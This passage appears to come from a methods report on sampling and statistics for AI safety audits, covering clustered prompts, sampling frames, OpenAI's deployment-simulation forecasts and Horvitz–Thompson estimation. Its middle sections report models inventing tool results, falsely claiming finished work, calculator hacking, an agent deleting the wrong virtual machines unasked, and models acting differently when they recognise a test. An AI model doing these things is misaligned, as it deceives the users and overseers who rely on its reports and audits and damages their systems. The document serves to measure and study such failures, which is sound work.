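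Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and multiplied the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for clustered samples to between 93 and 98 percent. On SWE-bench, published results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ. The company could likewise use careful labels from its previous audit, though Qiu recommends a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources. If the sample will include a large share of the available clusters, planning it also requires a correction. Without that correction, Qiu's predictions of how much clustering would widen the spread of scores were off by 13 to 35 percent.

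### The rate per prompt and the rate per response

When auditors sample several responses to each prompt, "the unsafe rate" can mean two things. Let q be a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it is unsafe. The rate per response is the average of q over all prompts. The share of prompts that draw at least one unsafe response in m attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^m, which rises with m. An attacker who can keep trying benefits from this higher rate, while a user who asks once faces the rate per response.

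The Claude 2 model card gives only a rate per prompt, with 4 of 328 prompts flagged. But as Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.22 percent of the total. The card mentions that about half the responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, while nearly all other prompts drew none that Anthropic flagged. Harmful responses were therefore strongly clustered by prompt, and a confidence interval for the rate per response would require the number of harmful responses to each prompt. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found none that reported how its items depended on one another.

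A report that gives both rates, as Anthropic's did for attacks with hidden instructions, lets readers see the clustering. In nine of the 40 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If attacks had succeeded at the overall rate of 9.26 percent in every scenario, the chance of even one such scenario would have been less than one in a million, so the scenarios must have differed greatly.

### New prompts or more responses?

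An audit with a fixed budget has to choose between writing new prompts and sampling more responses to the ones it has. Suppose a new prompt costs C to write and set up, and each response costs c to generate and read. Then N prompts with m responses each cost N(C + mc). The variance of the estimated rate per response is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / N

With a budget of B, the audit can afford N = B/(C + mc) prompts. Substituting this and multiplying out leaves only two terms that depend on m:

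mcρ + C(1 − ρ)/m

Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best number of responses per prompt:

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose the company builds its own test tasks. A task takes 90 minutes to build, each run takes 10 minutes to read, and ρ is 0.5. The formula gives an optimum of √(9 × 1) = 3 runs per task. In 100 hours the experts could build 50 tasks and read 150 runs, for an effective sample size of 75. With one run per task, they could build 60 tasks, for an effective sample size of 60. With ten runs per task, they could build 31 tasks and read 310 runs, but the effective sample size would be only 56.

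Since m must be a whole number, one response per prompt is best whenever C/c is below 2ρ/(1 − ρ), the point at which one and two responses do equally well. At ρ = 0.5, one response is best if a new prompt costs less than twice as much as another response. At ρ = 0.1, the new prompt must cost less than about a fifth as much. If new prompts are free, as they usually are when auditors draw from logs, one response is always best, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a related estimate. If the company's 10,000 transcripts include several runs of some tasks, the experts should prefer runs of tasks they haven't yet read, as long as they weight the results so that each task counts in proportion to how often it was run.

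*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in which differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Using the budget for new questions first, and for rewordings of the prompt once the questions ran out, roughly halved the error.

The formula applies only to estimating the rate per response. Auditors who want to know how often an attacker who retries would succeed need repeated responses to the same prompt, and measuring outputs that appear only once in thousands of responses requires other methods. Estimating ρ between responses also requires repeats, but an audit with one response per prompt doesn't need ρ.

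### A fixed set of prompts or all prompts like them

Whether differences between prompts add to the error depends on the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

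The same data can give very different margins of error for these two kinds of claim. Suppose auditors sample five responses to each of 100 prompts, find an unsafe rate of 10 percent, and estimate ρ at 0.5. For a claim about all similar prompts, the variance formula above gives a margin of about 4.6 percentage points. For a claim about these 100 prompts, the ρ inside the brackets drops out because the audit has covered every prompt, and the margin shrinks to about 1.9 points. Sampling more responses to the same prompts could bring this second margin arbitrarily close to zero, but the margin for all similar prompts would never fall below about 4.2 points without new prompts.

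*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when an audit samples M of the N₀ items in a fixed set, the part of the variance due to differences between items is multiplied by 1 − M/N₀. This part is zero when the audit covers every item, and then only repeated runs can improve the estimate further.

Evaluators commonly estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A safety claim about users' future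 prompts needs the wider interval. It also needs test prompts that resemble what users will send, which no interval can guarantee.

A claim about an agent may have to generalize across scaffolds as well as prompts. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined rankings on 22 agent benchmarks with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone, across scaffolds. Nine of the benchmarks had data from only two or three scaffolds each. With so few, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.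 If the company's claim is about its agent as deployed, one scaffold is enough. If customers will run the model in their own software, the audit has to include several scaffolds, however many tasks it already has.

### Models that allow for dependence

The effective sample size is a shortcut. It corrects the variance, but it is usually not a whole number and is not a count of trials, so Kaur advises against using it in the exact binomial formula. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model instead. This assumes that the prompts' elicitation probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, which described an auditor's prior belief in the last section and here describes how prompts differ. The overall unsafe rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all m responses to one prompt are safe is

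[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

To get the zero-failure bound for clustered data, raise the probability that a prompt passes all its runs to the power of the number of prompts, and set the result to 0.05. For Huang's 114 tasks with four runs each, the bound is 0.76 percent if ρ is 0.1 and 1.26 percent if ρ is 0.5. The design-effect shortcut gives 0.85 and 1.63 percent, so it is conservative here. Both methods require a value of ρ from another source. Without a defensible value, the auditor should report the 2.6 percent bound, which counts each task once.

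Beta distributions also help to predict what happens over many attempts. If a task succeeds in all five of its runs, its observed success rate is 100 percent, which taken literally predicts success in the next 60 as well. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compared such literal predictions with predictions from a mixture of Beta distributions fitted to all tasks together. With five trials per task, the mixture reduced the average error in predicting repeated success over 60 runs from 13–15 percentage points to 1–7. On two of the three datasets, however, the literal method was better at predicting results over no more runs than had already been made. Similarly, a prompt that produced safe responses in all five runs may still produce an unsafe one in the next 60.

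A *generalized linear mixed model* can handle several layers of clustering at once. It expresses the log-odds of an unsafe response, ln[p/(1 − p)], as the sum of an overall level, an effect for the template, an effect for the prompt and so on. The effects of each kind follow a normal distribution whose width is estimated from the data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used an effect for each prompt because it ran the same prompts, including some from a safety benchmark, repeatedly under different conditions.

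Keller and colleagues found that such statistical models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. This added precision depends on additional assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data. The statistical models also show where the variation comes from. The tested AI models averaged about 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one with word problems about small tables and the other with problems about logical validity. According to NIST, the AI models were more consistent on each question in the table set, but their results varied more from question to question. Under the allocation formula, repeated responses are therefore less useful for the table problems, which the average scores alone would not show.

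If an audit finds no failures, the standard way of fitting a mixed model breaks down because the best-fitting log-odds of failure are infinitely low. *Hierarchical Bayesian* models avoid this by adding prior distributions for the overall level and for the spread of the effects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, intended partly for agent tests with fewer than 20 data points. The package relies mainly on *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data.

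In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all answers is about 78 percent, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two groups' scores. Luettgau and colleagues regard this as the better estimate, but which is better depends on the population of questions the audit is meant to represent. If users ask five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions, the plain average is closer to what they experience.

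Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the intervals from their model. Much of this difference arises because they compare one standard error with a 95 percent interval. For the coding questions, an ordinary 95 percent interval runs from about 44 to 50 percent, and theirs from 44 to 49. With thousands of answers per group, the two methods barely differ, and partial pooling matters mainly when groups are small.

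Pooling can also mislead a safety audit when groups are small. Suppose the company's other task types suggest that unsafe rates follow a Beta(1, 32) distribution, with an average of 3 percent. If the experts read 10 database migrations and find none unsafe, the pooled estimate for migrations is 2.3 percent, which is more sensible than zero. If they find three unsafe, the pooled estimate is 9.3 percent, although the observed rate is 30 percent. The lower figure is reasonable only if migrations are much like the company's other tasks. The audit may be meant to test this, so the experts should report the raw count of three in ten next to the pooled estimate.

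## Which population should the items be drawn from?

An upper bound covers only the kinds of item the auditors could have drawn. Suppose the company's experts test a new version of the agent on 400 benchmark tasks and find no unsafe runs. The 0.75 percent bound then holds for tasks like those in the benchmark, but the company wants to know how the agent will behave for its customers. Unless something links the benchmark to the customers' tasks, the result puts no upper limit on the unsafe rate in deployment.

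Kaur gives a short proof that a system can look safe in a test and still be unsafe in deployment. Let Q be the distribution of items in the test and P the distribution in deployment. Suppose the system is unsafe on every item in some region A and safe everywhere else, so that its unsafe rate is Q(A) in the test and P(A) in deployment. Q(A) can be tiny while P(A) is close to 1, and the test result can't rule this out. If Q(A) is 0.01 percent and P(A) is 99 percent, a sample of 400 test items will contain no failures 96 percent of the time, even though the system is unsafe on 99 percent of items in deployment.

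Such an extreme case is implausible only because we assume some link between test and deployment. The company could state this assumption explicitly, for example that no kind of task is more than w times as common among customers as in the benchmark, and that the agent behaves the same way on a given task in both settings. The unsafe rate in deployment is then at most w times the benchmark rate, so with w = 5 the bound rises from 0.75 percent to about 3.7 percent. If a share s of the customers' tasks has no counterpart in the benchmark, the company must add s to the bound, since the agent might act unsafely on all of them. The company therefore needs evidence about the mix of tasks and evidence that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

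### Benchmarks and ordinary use

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts from their words and from a neural network's representation of their meaning. Based on words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. Based on meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. Combining the benchmarks would not fix this mismatch, because the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries by two measures of distance between whole sets.

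Text similarity is only indirect evidence about unsafe rates. A model can respond safely to two prompts that look nothing alike, or refuse a request and then comply with a rewording of it. Kaur's comparison gives auditors reason not to assume the link, but it does not measure how much the unsafe rates differ.

It also covers only ordinary use. Some users of a deployed model ask for harmful help, and some attack it deliberately, perhaps in another language, in code or through role-play. AdvBench could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could show whether it does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

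### What each frame can support

Some test prompts come from real traffic but still do not represent it. OpenAI's safety reports use a set called Challenging Prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 responded unsafely to 6.7 percent of the prompts about sexual content and 21 percent of those about harassment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0.11 and 0.063 percent in a large sample of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. These are lower by factors of about 60 and 330, so no single conversion factor fits both. For extremism, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had no failures on the Challenging Prompts, but their failure rates in real traffic ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

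Choosing prompts because older models failed on them also makes a newer model look better by comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for prompts that automated attackers had designed to break earlier GPT models. Those models' lower refusal rates were expected and do not represent how the models perform on real traffic.

The main sampling frames compare as follows.

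| Frame | Claim it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | How often a model fails on the kinds of request the benchmark's writers chose | How common those requests are, and failures the writers did not foresee |
| Red-team prompts | What particular attackers achieved with a given effort | Ordinary use and other attackers |
| Public chat logs | Rough failure rates in ordinary chat, for models from any developer | Recent uses, most agent work, and people who did not share their chats |
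| Past production traffic | Failure rates if people use the new model as they used the old one | New uses, and users whose data the developer may not analyze |
| Live traffic | Failure rates in actual use during the period observed | Everything before release, and later changes in use |

Live traffic comes closest to the population of interest, and OpenAI runs an automated monitor on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But a monitor finds failures in live traffic only after they have happened to someone. The company's 10,000 transcripts are past production traffic. They are the right sampling frame for a claim about those runs, but they contain only the old version's behavior. To learn about a new version before release, the company has to run the new agent on the old tasks.

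### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI does this with a method it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly at random from conversations with an earlier model, cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated audit then searched the responses for kinds of misbehavior that weren't already on a list. For each kind on the list, a judge with fixed instructions labeled the responses, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After release, the researchers had the same judge label real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

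The unit is a single response, so the method doesn't capture how a user would react to the new model or what would happen next, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The same judge labels the simulated and real conversations, so a forecast can match the outcome even if both differ from the true unsafe rate, for example because the judge misses half of all failures in both.

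The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four GPT-5-series models. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. These included forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool result or claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

The main test was GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real outcomes. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

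### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses each category's rate with the previous model as the forecast for the new model. The other converts results on the Challenging Prompts into production rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. This second method is available only for nine categories of forbidden content.

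For each category they scored a forecast rate p against the K cases that the judge found among N real responses, using the negative log-likelihood

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

The score is lower when the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The score was divided by N, and the differences between methods were averaged over the categories.

The simulation did not predict the real rates better than the previous model's rates did. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis that Williams and colleagues had listed as primary. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. For invented tool results, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 207, up from 65 with GPT-5.2. For claims that the model made despite indicating in its reasoning that they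 were untrue, the simulation forecast 127, but the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's was 268. Without this category, the average would have favored the simulation.

The simulation scored better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), compared with eight of nine (p = 0.006) in the blinded April analysis. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Correcting it made that baseline stronger, so they do not present the final result as confirmatory.

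The simulation was more useful when behavior changed. In the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in eight. In the other nine categories, it was closer in only three, as expected, because the previous rate is already a good forecast when little changes. Over three model releases, 13 changes of at least that size occurred in categories that the Challenging Prompts also covered. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts for seven. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the results could not indicate a direction.

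Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because some categories are always far more common than others, so even an older model's rates correlate strongly with a new model's. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure for planning, a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large.

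### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, down from 11 for GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

An ordinary confidence interval would not have shown how far off the forecast could be, because it accounts only for random sampling error. If the forecast came from about 200,000 simulated responses, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it was based on about three cases, and the 95 percent upper bound would be about 4 per 100,000.

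To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with what it had done there. Because the mix of conversations was the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that worked differently. They also compared simulated GPT-5.4 responses to old and new conversations to isolate the effect of a changed mix. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The weak assumption was therefore that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, even though the test used real conversations.

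The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that served real users, which they have since fixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulations of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. To predict what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated both models on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the results. This comparison cancels out a bias that affects both models equally, but not one that affects a habit of only one model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Each such improvement may make the next forecast better, but it also shortens the method's track record.

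### How rare a new failure could the audit detect?

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. They tested this on real traffic after release, with about 700,000 conversations. The threshold in their appendix depends on three choices. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, that there were at most 10 such kinds, and that the total chance of missing one should be at most 5 percent. Dividing this 5 percent among 10 kinds leaves 0.5 percent for each, so the threshold θ is the smallest rate for which

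Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005

The threshold is 0.00286 percent. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and only one sample in 200 would contain fewer than 10. For a single kind of failure that auditors recognize from one case, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004 percent. The threshold is higher because it allows for ten kinds of failure and for an audit that might overlook a handful of cases.

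As predicted, the audit found no new kind of failure. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a failure that appears 10 or more times, and there is little evidence for this. In a retrospective test, the automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have discovered calculator hacking before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

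### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't normally see a developer's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

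The average combines kinds of behavior with very different errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar analysis with five OpenAI models. Errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor of OpenAI's coding agent would learn little from such conversations, but an auditor of a chatbot's answers about self-harm might learn a good deal.

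Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several developers. For the 11 models also ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior, the two rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). They suggest that behavior in ordinary chats may help predict behavior in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence. They do not know which explanation is right, so the match is not yet a reason to replace high-stakes tests with chat logs.

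### Simulating agents

An agent's next action depends on files, servers and other programs, so the conversation alone is not enough to recreate its situation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the audit is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools, working with about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then saw a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

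The company could simulate its new agent in the same way. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious oversteps than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of the model's internal use found increases of similar size. In one monitored case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines, but the agent couldn't find them and wiped three others without asking. OpenAI does not treat these results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the agent differently from its own staff. OpenAI also sampled the 120,000 runs only from those for which it had the complete state of the code, which may exclude messier projects.

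### When the system recognizes a test

A model may behave differently on items that it recognizes as tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This is a sampling problem as well as a psychological-sounding one. Let r_T be the unsafe rate on items the system takes for tests, r_D the rate on items it takes for real use, and s the share of audit items that it recognizes as tests. The audit then estimates

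s × r_T + (1 − s) × r_D

Adding more items of the same kind brings the estimate closer to this mixture, not to r_D. Suppose the company's agent oversteps in 3 percent of the runs it believes are real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99 percent of the audit items, the expected rate in the audit is 0.03 percent, and an audit of 400 items will find no overstepping 89 percent of the time. If it recognizes every item, even an audit of a million items will find none. Runs the agent believes are real correspond to region A in Kaur's proof because they are almost absent from the test and common in deployment.

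Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it, which they call *metagaming*. The results, in percent of items, were:

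| Source of items | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9 to 100 | 0 | 0.84 to 29.06 |

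The copy mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

None of these measures gives s directly. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the question while it was working. Souly and colleagues separate these cases by measuring both what models mention unprompted and what they can distinguish on request. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. The developer of the Beam model compares how often the model's reasoning mentions testing in evaluations and in deployment traffic, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a lack of such mentions is not evidence that the model is unaware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites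 work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models may have behaved more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mentioned being tested.

The direction of the error is also uncertain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model which thinks its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in reality, so the audit overestimates the unsafe rate. If the model instead behaves well because it recognizes an alignment test, the audit underestimates the rate. An auditor therefore can't correct for the error by adding a safety margin in one direction. For most of the models in that investigation, a majority of runs included reasoning about whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

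Test detection can also distort red-team results. Kaur notes that if the audited model behaves better because it detects the test, the attackers' success rate on a model known to be unsafe overstates what they could have found in the audited model. The problem may be growing. According to the publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluations in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this undermined its tests.

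The simulation reduces the problem by using items with few signs of a test, but this works only for situations that already occur in real traffic. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by an artificial environment, which better engineering can reduce, from awareness caused by the task itself. If nobody yet uses a model for some high-stakes task, the task itself is good evidence of a test, however realistic the files and tools look.

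### What remains uncovered

Even a faithful simulation covers only the conversations in its sampling frame. OpenAI's study included only users who let their data be used to improve models. It left out temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who use the models through their own software, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but some may be related to risk. If the excluded conversations make up 20 percent of all use and are unsafe in 0.1 percent of cases, while the others are unsafe in 0.01 percent, the overall rate is 0.028 percent, nearly three times the simulated rate. If auditors know nothing about the excluded conversations, they can only limit their claim to the population they sampled.

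Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehavior rates during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although some of that variation may reflect OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. They sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been better. The company should date its sample and repeat the audit as its customers' tasks change.

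New uses are harder to sample because they don't exist when the auditors draw the items. People may give a more capable agent tasks that nobody gave the old one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results from similar GPT-5 models do not show that forecasts would hold if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. A limited release to a few customers would supply some of the missing items, but it would expose those customers to the failures.

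A sample can miss rare failures even when its frame includes every user and every use. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Auditors can oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from more common events, but neither method will reveal a failure that depends on a new ability that no old conversation requires.

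## How should a small reading budget be spread over many items?

Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 runs are unsafe, a rate of 0.5 percent. If the experts read 400 transcripts at random, they will find two unsafe ones on average. Finding exactly two gives a two-sided 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 1.8 percent, which is too wide for most decisions. The experts can also learn little from two cases about what unsafe runs have in common. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate of a judge's sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed faults. Even at a fault rate of 10 percent, people would have to read about 1,000 random transcripts to find that many.

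Simple random sampling remains the standard of comparison because it requires no guess about where the failures are. The experts can improve on it by reading more transcripts where they expect failures and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

### Dividing the transcripts into groups

In *stratified sampling*, auditors divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose the company's judge flags 500 of the 10,000 transcripts. The experts read 200 flagged transcripts and find 60 unsafe, then read 200 unflagged ones and find none. To estimate the overall unsafe rate, they weight each group's rate by the group's share of the population:

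Σ (N_h/N) × (k_h/n_h)

Here N_h is the number of transcripts in group h, n_h is the number read, and k_h is the number found unsafe. The flagged group contributes 0.05 × 30 percent and the unflagged group contributes nothing, so the estimate is 1.5 percent. The raw share of unsafe transcripts among the 400 read is 15 percent, ten times as high, because half of the transcripts read came from the flagged group, which makes up 5 percent of the population.

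If p_h is the true unsafe rate in group h, the variance of the estimate is

Σ (N_h/N)² × [p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h] × (1 − n_h/N_h)

The last factor shrinks as the experts read more of a group. If 30 percent of flagged runs and 0.1 percent of unflagged runs are actually unsafe, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for a simple random sample of 400 transcripts. The experts would have to read about 2,100 transcripts in a simple random sample to reach the same standard error.

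They can also choose how to divide the 400 readings. One more reading in group h lowers the variance by about (N_h/N)² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². The best division makes this gain equal in all groups, since otherwise moving a reading from one group to another would help. It follows that

n_h ∝ N_h × √[p_h(1 − p_h)]

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, assigns more readings to large groups and to groups whose items differ most from one another. If transcripts in some groups take longer to read, the auditor also divides each group's allocation by the square root of its time per reading.

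The formula is hard to apply because it requires the rates the audit is meant to find. With 30 percent of flagged runs unsafe, the experts should read 117 unflagged transcripts if the unflagged rate is 0.01 percent, 227 if it is 0.1 percent and 298 if it is 0.5 percent. Estimating the rates from a small pilot can fail when unsafe runs are rare. If 1 percent of the unflagged group is unsafe, experts who read 20 of its transcripts will find no unsafe run 82 percent of the time, and the formula would then give the group no further readings.

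Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that in experiments comparing a treatment with a control, allocation based on a small pilot can give a less precise result than an equal split, particularly when the groups are about equally variable or when extreme values are common. An auditor with little prior evidence should therefore set a generous minimum allocation for every group.

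A near-optimal division of the budget usually loses little. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews an audit saves by sending a different share of each group's items to human reviewers. The saving reaches 12.9 percent when the LLM judge's ratings explain 80 percent of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10 percent in the other. It is smaller when the judge predicts human ratings about equally well in both groups.

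### Unequal but known chances

Strata are a special case of a more general method, in which every item can have its own chance of selection. Let π_i be the inclusion probability of item i, and let y_i be 1 if the item is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces to a paper from 1952, divides each sampled label by the item's inclusion probability:

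(1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i, summed over the sampled items

An item with a 2 percent chance of selection thus represents 50 items. In the running example, each flagged transcript had a 40 percent chance of selection (200/500), so it represents 2.5 transcripts. The 60 unsafe transcripts represent 150 runs, which again gives 1.5 percent.

To see that this estimate is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if the sample includes item i and 0 if it does not. The sum over the sampled items then equals the sum of I_i × y_i/π_i over the whole population. The average value of I_i over all the samples the design could produce is π_i, by definition. The average of each term is therefore π_i × y_i/π_i = y_i, and the average of the whole estimate is (1/N) × Σ y_i, the true unsafe rate.

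When a design can draw the same item more than once, auditors use the *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* instead. If each of n draws selects item i with probability p_i, the estimate is

(1/N) × (1/n) × Σ y_i/p_i, summed over the draws

A single draw gives y_i/p_i with probability p_i, so its average is Σ y_i, and averaging n such draws changes nothing.

The proof requires the probabilities to be known and nonzero, but it does not require a good judge. A useless judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the version for strata, which holds for any grouping of the items and any division of the readings among the groups, as long as the audit reads at least one item from each group. Unbiasedness describes the average over many possible samples, so the estimate from the company's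 one sample can still be far off.

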